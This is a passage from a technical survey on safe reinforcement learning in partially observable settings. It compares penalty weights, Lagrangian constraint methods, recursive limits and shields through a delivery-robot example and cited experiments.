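Since D and C are hard to measure, the learning algorithm uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, which amounts to assuming that C is 1. If the resulting penalty is too small, the agent's accidents lower its estimates and the penalty grows. In a grid with a lava cell, the learned penalty rose as the agent's moves became more random. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and every collision ended the run. The robot collided often when trained with a standard algorithm or either of two constrained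 ones, even though the constrained ones had a cost limit of zero. With the learned penalty, it collided far less but earned lower returns. Its range finder reported the distances to surrounding objects, so nothing like a closed bedroom door hid the danger. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, recommend the same estimate and point out that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

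Both bounds assume that states are observed and that useful activity ends with a violation. Neither assumption holds for the delivery robot, which risks disturbing someone because it cannot tell an occupied room from an empty one, and which continues to its destination after a disturbance.

### Better hearing or a longer detour

Improving the robot's hearing raises the penalty needed for full compliance. At 99% accuracy, listening and entering only after hearing "quiet" takes 4.82 minutes on average and disturbs someone in 0.3% of runs. The robot chooses this over the detour unless the penalty weight exceeds 3.176 / 0.003, or about 1,059 minutes.

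| Hearing accuracy | Length of detour | Weight above which the robot never violates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 45.3 |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 1,059 |
| 99.9% | 8 minutes | 10,659 |
| 100% | 8 minutes | 9.3 |
| 80% | 80 minutes | 789 |

The required weight grows without limit as the robot's hearing accuracy approaches 100%, but drops to 9.3 at exactly 100%, because the robot can then listen, enter and still comply. With a weight of 50 and 80% accuracy, the robot always takes the detour. If its accuracy rises to 99%, it begins to disturb people, though only in 3 of 1,000 deliveries.

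With a longer detour of 80 minutes and a weight of 50, the expected totals are 17 minutes for entering at once, 35.64 for listening first and 80 for the detour. The robot no longer listens before entering and disturbs someone in 30% of runs, whereas a shield would still make it take the detour.

Whether this is a fault depends on where the weight came from. If the user would give up at most 50 minutes to keep an occupant from being disturbed, the robot is right not to spend 78 minutes avoiding a 30% chance of a disturbance. But the designer may have chosen 50 because the robot behaved well in the first house. The weight then depends on that house's floor plan and microphone as much as on the user's wishes, and the designer has to recalculate it whenever the floor plan or microphone changes.

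Using an enormous weight to avoid this work makes learning harder. At 99% accuracy and a weight of 1,059, the listening policy produces no violation in 997 runs out of 1,000 and a huge loss in the other 3. A trial of 200 runs has a 55% chance of containing no violations. A learner would need about 3,400 runs to estimate the average penalty with a standard error of one minute, compared with about 116 at 80% accuracy and a weight of 45.3. *CSPO* likewise warns that large penalties make a learner's updates noisier and can make the learner overly cautious.

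### Instructions about sequences, and preferences learned from choices

Some preferences concern the order of events, such as "do not enter the bedroom until you have knocked". A penalty on being in the bedroom cannot express this, because the robot's position is the same whether or not it knocked. Designers can write such instructions in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen before, after or until something else. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. The automaton for this example needs three states: "not knocked", "knocked" and "violated". The designer combines it with the POMDP and applies a penalty of w when it moves to "violated". The result is also an ordinary POMDP, with up to three times as many states.

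If a preference depends only on whether the robot has knocked, the robot always knows which state the automaton is in. For "wait until the occupant has left", the robot may not know whether the condition has been met, so its belief has to cover the automaton's state too. Discounting also lets the robot gain by postponing a violation. With a discount factor of 0.95 per minute, the penalty for a violation eight minutes from now counts only 66% as much as the penalty for one now.

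Users may find it easier to choose between examples than to write formulas or weights. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, test this approach with a robot that sets a table in a simulated apartment. Completing the task is a hard requirement, while the user's preferences are penalties that the planner tries to keep low. The preferences concern whether containers such as cupboards end up open or closed, how many containers the robot operates, and the order of its sub-tasks. The user picks the better run from each of ten pairs, and a neural network infers the preferences from these choices.

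When simulated users always chose the run that suited them better, the best network identified all three preferences in 72% of cases. A simple method that picked at random among the preferences consistent with every choice did so in 90%. But people are less consistent. With a level of error typical in this kind of research, the best network identified all three in 22% of cases and the simple method in 7%.

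Narcomey and colleagues infer which preferences a user has, but not how much weight each one should get. They give every preference equal importance, although they acknowledge that preferences can conflict. For example, if the cupboards start open, a user may want them closed but also want the robot to touch as few of them as possible. Their planner also works with a known state, so the experiment does not show how users would judge a risk the robot took without knowing the outcome.

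### How people choose the numbers

Bramblett and Srivastava object that even experts design rewards badly, and there is experimental evidence for this. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, over half of them PhD students, design a reward for a small simulated world. An agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners of a grid. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would have captured the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

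Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards failed to encode the task, because the best policy under those rewards fell short in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 rewards worked, but when they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. Participants had also tuned their rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms.

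Most participants (83%) made the mistake of rating each situation by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

This was one artificial task with a fully visible state, and the participants were designing a reward for the goal, not a penalty for a preference. Still, people could easily make the same mistake with penalties. A user might feel that disturbing someone is ten times as bad as a minute's delay. That sounds like a strong preference, but with a weight of 10 the robot still goes into the bedroom, because the disturbance happens in only 30% of runs and the detour adds six minutes every time. The user compared the two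 events without considering how often each one happens or how long the detour is.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), including three of the same researchers, found similar errors in published work on self-driving cars. For nine published reward functions, they could calculate the acceptable risk, which is the crash probability at which driving and leaving the car parked score equally. Seven of the nine scored a drive that was certain to crash halfway higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest, driving would be acceptable for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

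A high penalty could teach an unskilled learner never to move, which is a possible defence of these low penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a low penalty and raise it gradually to the true value as the agent improves. The true value should reflect the risk that people accept, not how well the agent currently drives.

The designer can also use their test to choose a weight, by asking the user how likely an occupant must be before the robot should spend six extra minutes on the detour. If the answer is 5%, the weight is 6 / 0.05, or 120 minutes. The designer can then ask about the 80-minute detour, for which a weight of 120 implies a threshold of about two-thirds. A user who still answers 5% is not trading disturbances against minutes at a fixed rate, so no single weight will represent what they want.

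## Limits on expected violations

Someone who accepts the same 5% risk of a disturbance whether the detour takes 8 minutes or 80 has a limit in mind, not a price. A constrained POMDP takes such a limit as its input. It is a POMDP with a second quantity, a cost, whose expected total must stay below a stated number. If every violation costs 1, the expected total is N(π), the expected number of violations under policy π, and the problem is to

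maximise J(π) over all π in Π, subject to N(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is again the expected return on the goal and d is the limit.

*Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) describes such limits as hard constraints. A limit does exclude some policies, but it applies to an average over runs. With a limit of d = 0.03, a delivery robot that disturbs someone in 3% of deliveries fully complies.

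### Tossing a coin

Under a 3% limit, the fastest compliant deterministic policy is the 8-minute detour, because listening and entering only after "quiet" disturbs someone in 6% of runs. The robot can lower its average time by tossing a coin before each delivery. On heads it listens and enters only after "quiet", and on tails it takes the detour. This halves the violation rate to 3%, and the average time is halfway between 5.28 and 8 minutes, or 6.64. If the robot always listened and tossed the coin only after hearing "quiet", it would also meet the limit but would average 7.14 minutes, because it would spend a minute listening even on deliveries where the coin then sent it on the detour.

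Randomising between policies can help only when expected violations are limited. The policy with the best return may then exceed the limit, while a mixture of policies stays within it. Ho and colleagues note that, for this reason, a constrained POMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy.

### How the multiplier works

Most algorithms for constrained POMDPs turn the limit back into a penalty. They work with an expression called the Lagrangian:

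L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (N(π) − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λ · d is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises J(π) − λ · N(π). This is the penalised objective with λ as its weight. A primal-dual method searches for the policy and the multiplier together:

1. Start with a multiplier of zero.
2. Find or improve a policy for the objective with λ as the penalty weight.
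3. Estimate how many violations that policy commits on average.
4. Add η · (N(π) − d) to the multiplier, where η is a step size, and reset the result to zero if it is negative.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy has room to spare.

With a limit of 0.03 and a step size of 100, the delivery robot starts at a multiplier of zero, where it enters at once and disturbs someone in 30% of runs. The multiplier therefore rises by 100 × (0.30 − 0.03), to 27. At that weight, listening first is best. The violation rate drops to 6%, which is still above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 3 each round until it reaches 48. This exceeds the critical weight of 45.3, so the robot switches to the detour. It now commits no violations, so the multiplier falls back to 45 and the robot listens again. These two rounds then repeat, which gives the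 same half-and-half mixture as the coin toss, but spread over successive rounds.

The first 100 rounds average 3.48% violations, slightly over the limit because of the early rounds. This average excess shrinks over more rounds. If the multiplier is never reset to zero, it equals the step size times the sum of all excesses so far. In this example the multiplier never goes above 48, so the excesses never add up to more than 0.48 violations, however many rounds follow. Proofs that primal-dual methods meet their limits on average use the same argument.

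The multiplier also gives a lower bound on the average time of any compliant policy. At a multiplier of 20, the lowest total of time and penalty is 6.48 minutes, from listening first. Subtracting λ · d, which is 0.6, gives a bound of 5.88 minutes. The highest such bound, at a multiplier of 45.3, is exactly 6.64 minutes, the average time of the coin-tossing robot. The problem therefore has no duality gap, meaning that the best bound equals the best achievable value. This result depends on allowing randomized policies. Among deterministic policies, the best compliant time is 8 minutes, which leaves a gap of 1.36 minutes.

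Jamgochian and colleagues run the loop inside a planner that simulates many possible futures before each action. After each simulation, the planner compares the estimated cost of its currently preferred action with the limit and adjusts the multiplier. In one test, an agent unsure of its position had to reach a goal without going over a cliff. The planner's average cost was 0.090 against a limit of 0.1, and it earned more reward at that cost than any mixture of the results from a range of fixed weights. This could not happen with exact planning and closely spaced weights, because the constrained optimum is itself such a mixture. The gain must therefore come from how the search behaves, the spacing of the weights or chance. The planner is guaranteed to respect the limit only as the number of simulations grows without bound, so the guarantee does not hold if it has to act early.

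### Where no weight will do

For some limits, a constraint on expected violations is equivalent to an objective term whose weight the algorithm has tuned. With a limit of 6%, the best compliant policy is to listen first. Any fixed weight between 13.7 and 45.3 gives the same policy, so the designer could use one of those weights instead of the limit.

When the limit is 3%, no weight alone makes the planner choose the half-and-half mixture of listening and taking the detour. Listening scores better below a weight of 45.3, and the detour scores better above it. At exactly 45.3, both policies and every mixture of them total 8 minutes, so the planner could just as well return the listening policy, whose long-run violation rate of 6% is twice the limit. An engineer who stops the primal-dual loop and keeps the last policy gets either the listening policy or the detour, depending on the round.

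*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not depend on hidden states. In its example, an agent that observes everything moves between three places. From the middle place it must go to one of the two outer ones, and from an outer place it may stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer place and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. The agent can achieve this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, which gives each place a third of the time.

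The two requirements can be replaced with rewards, so that each step in the middle earns 1 and steps in the outer places earn λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the outer places. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent settles in the corresponding outer place and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. So the best weights exist and the problem has no duality gap, but maximising the weighted reward does not narrow down the choice of policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too.

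Their remedy is to train the agent to act for every value of the multipliers, as though these were part of the state, instead of looking for a single final policy. During operation, the agent keeps updating the multipliers from the rewards it collects, and changes its behaviour as they rise and fall. In the three-place example, it alternates between always leaving an outer place and always staying there. Neither behaviour is right by itself, but switching between them gives the right time averages. An ordinary primal-dual method that keeps learning while in use also switches, but more slowly, because the agent has to relearn its policy after each change in the multipliers. In their simulation, relearning took about 8,000 rounds, during which the constraint stayed violated.

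The theorem behind the remedy guarantees that the average over a single endless run satisfies every requirement with probability one, and that the expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. It assumes that some policy satisfies all the requirements by some margin, that rewards are bounded and that the agent's estimates are right on average. In a test where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

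In a delivery robot with this design, the multiplier would act as a record of past disturbances. Suppose the multiplier is at 45 and the robot disturbs someone after hearing "quiet", and the person reports it. With the step size used above, the multiplier rises by 97, and the robot takes the detour for the next 33 deliveries. The long-run rate of disturbances meets the limit, but the risk a sleeper faces tonight depends on how many people the robot happened to disturb last month. The robot also needs those reports, because without them it would have to update the multiplier using the risks it calculated, which are only as accurate as its model.

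### A limit that the agent expects to break

Ho and colleagues' rover example shows a different weakness of averages. In half of all runs, the rover's sensor reports rocks in the tunnel it prefers, and the expected wheel damage rises to 8. The rover enters anyway, because the other runs keep the average at the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The optimal policy in the example behaves this way and is deterministic, so the cause is neither a poor algorithm nor randomising.

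The paper also gives a simplified version with numerical rewards. Heading for the preferred tunnel and entering it regardless of the sensor's report earns 12, while committing to the other tunnel from the start earns 10. Both plans have an expected damage of 5. If the rover replans after a report of rocks and applies the limit of 5 to the damage still ahead, it turns back to the other tunnel and earns less than if it had gone there directly. In the paper's test, a planner that replanned this way earned only 6.12. In an ordinary POMDP, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the agent reaches it, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle fails when the limit applies only at the start, because whether the rover may enter after "rocks" depends on what it would have done after "no rocks".

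An operator with a hundred rovers might be content with this, because damage across the fleet averages 5, as requested, and the rewards are higher. If there is only one rover, or one person asleep behind a door, the operator probably cares about the expected damage at the moment of decision.

For such cases, Ho and colleagues define the recursively constrained POMDP. It imposes the limit at every history the policy can reach:

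expected cost so far + expected cost still to come ≤ limit

The agent keeps a remaining allowance and deducts the expected cost of each action, calculated from its belief when it acted, because it may never learn the true cost. Later costs are also discounted. Violations can still happen, but only because the agent was unsure of the state. It can no longer justify an excessive risk in one situation by the low risk it would have faced in another.

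Requiring the limits to hold in every history restores two properties of ordinary POMDPs. First, if any policy meets all the limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Each outcome of a random choice must meet the limits by itself, so the agent can do at least as well by always taking the best one. Second, a planner can use dynamic programming with the belief and the remaining allowance as the state, and an agent that replans reaches the same decisions as before.

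In the delivery example, a 6% limit on the average risk allows the robot to listen and then enter after "quiet". If the same limit applies at every belief, the robot can't enter, because the risk after "quiet" is 9.7%.

| Limit | Best policy if the limit applies to the average | Best policy if it applies at every belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Toss a coin between listening first and the detour: 6.64 minutes | Detour: 8 minutes |
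| 6% | Listen, enter if quiet: 5.28 minutes | Detour: 8 minutes |
| 10% | Enter at once in one delivery out of six, otherwise listen first: 4.73 minutes | Listen, enter if quiet: 5.28 minutes |
| 30% | Enter at once: 2 minutes | Enter at once: 2 minutes |

The stricter problem also has a drawback that Ho and colleagues do not discuss. A limit of 50% at every belief has the same effect as the 50% rule discussed earlier, so it also gives the robot a reason to switch off a free monitor that might report "noise". A limit on the average gives it no such reason, because the robot can ignore the monitor and follow its old policy with the same expected number of violations.

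Ho and colleagues wrote ARCS, an algorithm for the stricter problem. It grows a tree of histories and prunes the branches that cannot stay within their allowance. They compared it with several solvers for ordinary constrained POMDPs, allowing 300 seconds per problem. The table shows the results for ARCS and CGCP, a near-optimal solver for the ordinary problem. A run counts as a violation if its remaining allowance became negative.

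| Problem | CGCP: reward | CGCP: runs with a violation | ARCS: reward | ARCS: runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified rover | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 | 0% |
| Tiger with a cost limit | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 | 0% |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0% |

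CGCP did not enforce the stricter limit, so its violations are not failures. They show how common the rover's behaviour is among optimal policies for ordinary limits. Ho and colleagues call the rewards of ARCS competitive, which is true of the medium rock-sampling problem, but ARCS earned nearly 40% less in the small and large ones. The stricter limit explains some of that gap. The algorithm may explain some too, since it was slower than the others to find good policies on larger problems even when the limit was too loose to matter. ARCS is also not guaranteed to finish, but if it does, the policy it returns satisfies the limits.

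*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to planners that search by simulation. These planners normally use one multiplier for the whole search. A high value favours caution in every simulated future and a low value favours risk, so the search can miss a plan that takes risks now and is cautious later. The method gives each history its own multiplier, updated from the budget left at that point. On a version of the tiger problem, the share of runs that went over budget fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. On the cliff problem, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little loss of reward. On a third problem, where the budget was zero, the share rose from eight runs in ten to nine. The method has no guarantee for a planner that stops early.

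### Limits on the chance of any violation, and on every run

In the same tiger test, the planner with a single multiplier had an average cost of 0.66, below its limit of 0.9, but more than half of its runs exceeded 0.9. A user who would object to that many runs above 0.9 needs a limit on something other than the average cost.

A chance constraint caps the probability that a run contains any violation. It is never stricter than the same limit on the expected number of violations, because every run with a violation contains at least one. To enforce it exactly, the designer can add a marker to the hidden state that records whether a violation has occurred, and assign a cost of 1 to the first violation only. If later costs are not discounted, the expected total cost equals the probability of any violation. Every method for constrained POMDPs applies to the new problem, and any guarantee it gives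 on the expected total cost also holds for that probability.

A limit on the probability of any violation does not restrict further violations after the first. Suppose the user wants at most a 10% chance of any disturbance in a month of 30 deliveries, and the robot never finds out whether it has disturbed someone. If it takes the same small risk each day, it has to keep that risk to 0.35%, and saves under 5 minutes a month compared with always taking the detour. It could instead choose at random at the start of the month, with a 10% probability of entering the bedroom immediately every day. That also meets the limit, and saves an average of 18 minutes a month, but in the months when the robot enters daily, it disturbs the occupant nine times on average. Applying the cap at every history would rule this out, because once the robot had drawn daily entry, a violation would be almost certain.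 Ho and colleagues suggest that chance constraints would benefit from their recursive form, though they did not develop it.

A stricter limit applies to the cost of each run, so that no run may exceed the budget. The designer can enforce it by storing the remaining budget in the state, marking every state with a negative remaining budget as one to avoid, and computing a shield. The shield then guarantees that no run exceeds the budget, provided that the model includes every transition and cost that can occur. With a budget of zero disturbances, this limit is the ordinary hard constraint.

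A larger budget is useful only if the agent knows how much of it is left. Suppose the user tolerates two disturbances a month. If occupants always report a disturbance straight away, the robot can listen and enter after "quiet" until it has caused two disturbances, then take the detour for the rest of the month. It would reach the limit in about 54% of months. If nobody reports anything, the shield must count every entry as a possible disturbance, so the robot may enter only twice a month.

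The guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give for endless runs falls between a limit on every run and a limit on the average across runs. Each long run has to meet the limit by itself, so a robot cannot be careful in most houses and reckless in one. The guarantee does not limit what happens in any particular week.

### Learning with a limited memory

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent has a model from which it can compute its belief. Zaccaria and colleagues (October 2026) consider an agent that must learn by trial and error and whose best policy may depend on its entire history of actions and observations. They limit its memory to a window of its last l actions and the observations around them, and treat each possible window as a state. This gives a constrained problem with finitely many visible states, which a primal-dual method can solve.

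This works only if old information fades. Take two agents with different beliefs, and give both the same new action and observation. The assumption, called filter stability, is that the distance between their beliefs always shrinks by at least a fixed factor, 1 − κ. After l steps, an agent that has forgotten everything before the window then has nearly the same belief as one that remembers it all. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, the expected total reward or cost of a policy in the window model differs from the true one by at most

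δ(l) = 2 · (1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

A policy that just meets the limit in the window model could therefore exceed the real limit by δ(l). To prevent this, the designer lowers the limit in that model from d to d − δ(l). Every policy that meets the lower limit in the window model also meets the original limit in the real problem.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, κ is 0.5 (so differences in belief at least halve at each step), and the window covers 10 steps. Then δ is 2 × 0.5¹⁰ / 0.01, or about 0.195. If the original limit is 1, the agent has to aim for 0.805. With fewer than 8 steps, δ would exceed 1 and the lowered limit would be negative, so no policy could meet it. But with the five observations and four actions of the test problem that Zaccaria and colleagues use, a 10-step window has about 5 × 10¹³ possible contents, and their method keeps a separate entry for each. At these values, a window long enough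 to make the bound informative is too long to use. A shorter window would be enough in a problem where differences in belief shrink faster.

Filter stability can also fail altogether. Suppose the delivery robot can listen as often as it likes. It gives occupancy a probability of 0.3 before listening and 0.097 after one "quiet". Hearing "noise" would raise a belief of 0.3 to 0.632 and a belief of 0.097 to 0.3, so the distance between the two beliefs would grow from 0.20 to 0.33. Old observations keep their effect on the robot's belief because whether the room is occupied does not change while it listens. Their effect would fade if people were constantly coming and going. Zaccaria and colleagues cite a sufficient condition of this kind, which is that the state changes unpredictably enough relative to how much each observation reveals.

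If the assumption holds and some policy stays below the limit by a sufficient margin, their theorem bounds both the lost reward and the excess over the limit. With the lowered limit, the bound on the excess has two parts. One reflects errors in the agent's estimates, and the other shrinks with the square root of the number of learning rounds. For the values above and four actions, the second part falls to 0.1 only after more than 12 million rounds, although worst-case bounds like this are usually loose. They say no earlier work had bounded both the lost reward and the excess after a finite amount of learning in a constrained POMDP.

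The theorem's guarantee applies to the average over all the policies the agent tries while learning, not to any single policy, including the last. To use the guarantee, an engineer can store all the policies and pick one at random before each run, which makes the expected cost of a run equal to that average. The agent may also exceed the limit many times before the average settles. In tests on a 7 × 7 grid with unsafe cells, both the lost reward and the excess cost came close to zero as learning went on, and closer with longer windows. The main test gave the algorithm exact values in the window model, to separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of poor estimates.

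### Rates that a user can state

A limit is only useful if somebody can choose it sensibly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people find limits easier to choose than weights. They worked on video game characters, where a designer knows how a character should behave but not what reward would produce that behaviour. In their approach, the designer defines a cost that is 1 at every step where some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, and the limit is the largest share allowed, a number between 0 and 1. If costs are on an arbitrary scale, designers may first have to train an unconstrained agent to see which values are typical.

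Roy and colleagues first showed how poorly fixed penalties can work as an alternative to limits on expected violations. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement and trained a new agent for every combination. With the first requirement alone, all seven weights satisfied it, and many also gave good performance. With the first two, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. The two weights differed by a factor of 4 in one of these combinations and 20 in the other, so neither would have been easy to guess. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations worked.

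Roy and colleagues then used a primal-dual method to set the weights. It worked when they imposed each of five requirements separately. When they imposed all five at once, the agent met every limit but never learned to reach the goal, because it had settled into behavior that it could not improve without breaking some limits for a while. They solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Whenever the agent fell short, the multiplier for this requirement increased the weight of the main reward. The agent then met all the limits and completed the task after 10 million training steps, about a hundredth of the number used in the search over 343 combinations. The approach also worked with four requirements in a larger and more realistic game world.

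Multipliers can also grow too large. In one test, the agent was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps this was replaced with a requirement it could meet. By then the ordinary multiplier had become so large that learning collapsed. Learning recovered in a version that rescales the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to one. Someone monitoring a multiplier can therefore treat a continued rise as a warning that the limit may be unattainable.

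These experiments show that an algorithm can find weights for given rates more reliably than a grid search. They do not test whether users can state the rates, because the researchers chose all of them. The agents also saw all the information they needed about the state. A rate depends on what is counted. The delivery robot that listens first disturbs someone in 6% of deliveries but in 9.7% of entries, so a user who asks for "under 8%" has to say whether they mean deliveries or entries. Roy and colleagues count time steps, so an agent allowed to spend 1% of its time on lava can use it all in one long visit.

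When circumstances change, a limit on the violation rate controls violations more reliably than a penalty weight does. With a penalty of 50 minutes, lengthening the detour from 8 minutes to 80 made the delivery robot enter at once instead of taking the detour, which raised its violation rate from zero to 30%. Under a 3% limit, the robot randomizes between listening first and taking the detour in both cases, and its violation rate stays at 3%. With the longer detour, however, the average delivery takes 56 minutes, and the multiplier rises from 45 to 789 minutes per violation. The user never agreed to that exchange rate and might reject it, so a designer who asks for a violation limit should also report the resulting multiplier.

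## What compliance costs in achieved goals

With an 80-minute detour, a 3% limit on disturbances raises the delivery robot's average time from 2 minutes to 56. The difference of 54 minutes is the price of compliance, which is the goal performance lost by the best compliant policy, compared with the best policy when nobody has stated a preference:

price of compliance = max J(π) over Π − max J(π) over C

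In the original house, where the detour takes 8 minutes, a user's preference for no disturbances at all adds 8 − 2 = 6 minutes to each delivery.

### Conflict and uncertainty

Even a robot that could see into the bedroom would lose time to this preference. It would enter in the 70% of runs where the room is empty and take the detour in the rest, for an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 minutes. So 1.8 of the 6 minutes lost are due to someone being in the room. The other 4.2 minutes come from detours around an empty room, which the robot takes because it can't see inside.

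No sensor can save more than 4.2 minutes. To recover any of the other 1.8 minutes, a designer has to shorten the detour or persuade the user to accept some disturbances.

| Requirement | What the robot can sense | Average time | Price from conflict | Price from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | Whether anyone is inside | 3.8 minutes | 1.8 | 0 |
| No disturbances | One camera check | 5.64 minutes | 1.8 | 1.84 |
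| No disturbances | Sound at the door | 8 minutes | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Disturbances in at most 6% of runs | Sound at the door | 5.28 minutes | 1.44 | 1.84 |

The conflict is smaller in the last row because a robot that could see would also use its allowance by driving through an occupied room in 6% of runs.

Strict guarantees are most wasteful when violations would be rare anyway. If the bedroom were occupied in 1% of runs, the robot that only listens would still lose 6 minutes per run, on average 0.06 to conflict and 5.94 to uncertainty, because 99 of every 100 detours would be needless.

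The part of the loss due to uncertainty can also be negative. Suppose the key to a forbidden shortcut is in one of a hundred drawers. A robot that doesn't know which drawer wouldn't search for the key even if the shortcut were allowed, so the ban only hurts a robot that knows where the key is.

### How a restriction can improve the result

The price of compliance can't be negative, because the best policy in C is also in Π. It is tempting to conclude that a restriction can only lower performance. That is true of exact optima, but real planners and learners stop short of the optimum by some amount, the search loss, and a restriction changes this too. A restricted agent ends up ahead when

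search loss without the restriction − search loss with it > price of compliance

Carr and colleagues' random baseline policies show how large the effect can be. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent that picked moves at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. In a pursuit task, an agent moving at random reached the escape door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. With a shield, a learner that starts from random behaviour and earns reward only at the goal therefore has far more successes to learn from.

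Part of this gain comes from a program that had already analysed the model to find out which moves were safe, so the agent did not have to work this out itself.

### Solvers that ignored the preferences

Bramblett and Srivastava ran DESPOT and SARSOP on their test problems without the user's rules. SARSOP never converged to a policy, which they attribute to the long horizon. DESPOT could not run on Lane Merger, the largest problem, and reached the goal in only 0.5% of runs on Graph Rock Sample. It did so poorly there because it lacked the rules, which specify which rocks the rover should consider and when to scan them, and so are closer to a plan than to a restriction.

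On the other two problems, DESPOT's expected cost was lower than that of the compliant policies, by 20.0% on Spaceship Repair and 13.3% on Store Visit. Following the rules therefore made the agent 25% and 15% slower, respectively. These would be low estimates of the slowdown, since an exact solver might have beaten DESPOT, but the comparison is only approximate because DESPOT ran on variations of the two problems.

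DESPOT's behaviour fitted the rules in 7.3% of runs on Spaceship Repair and in none on Store Visit. The test allowed any setting of the thresholds, but it was strict about actions because the lists prescribe one for every belief. A single scan or turn out of place makes a run non-compliant, even if the user would not have minded.

The solvers optimised only time to the goal and did not receive the preferences in any form, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether hard constraints work better than penalties. A test of the two approaches would give one solver the rules as hard constraints and another the same rules as penalties, try a range of penalty weights, and compare how quickly each reaches the goal at equal rates of violation.

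### Learners with a shield and learners with a penalty

The experiments of Carr and colleagues come closer, because most of their unshielded learners received a penalty for violations. The study ran learning algorithms that were standard in 2022 on six small simulated tasks.

| Task | Reward for success | Penalty for a violation | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks: collect a good rock and deliver it | 10 for each of the two steps | 10 | 331 | 19 seconds |
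| Refuel: cross a grid on limited energy | 10 | None, but the episode ends | 270 | 6 seconds |
| Evade: reach a door before a faster robot | 10 | None | 4,232 | 142 seconds |
| Avoid: reach a corner past patrolling robots | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,976 | 167 seconds |
| Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,705 | 116 seconds |
| Obstacle: leave a maze of hidden traps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 2 seconds |

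The main results are for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely if they were taken in episodes that earned more reward. Only the shielded learners avoided violations altogether, and they usually earned more reward and improved sooner.

In Avoid, an agent trained without the shield stayed in a corner that the patrols could not reach, losing one point per step, for a return of −100. The best possible return was 991. A penalty of 1,000 had taught the agent to stay safe but also to give up on the goal. In Obstacle, by contrast, an agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, took too much risk. It was unsure which of several cells it occupied, and moving south from some of them led into a trap. It still rated a move south at 784 and a move west at 733, so it went south and hit the trap.

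When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. So the penalties were adequate in themselves, and the learner failed because they were combined with a hidden state. A denser reward, with extra points for getting closer to the target, sped up early learning but could harm the final result, apparently because it encouraged unshielded agents to take risks.

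The shield also gave its agents information about the model that the other agents lacked. A test in Obstacle partly controls for this. One unshielded agent received its observation, the list of states it might be in and the list of moves the shield would allow. It still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation but could not make the disallowed moves.

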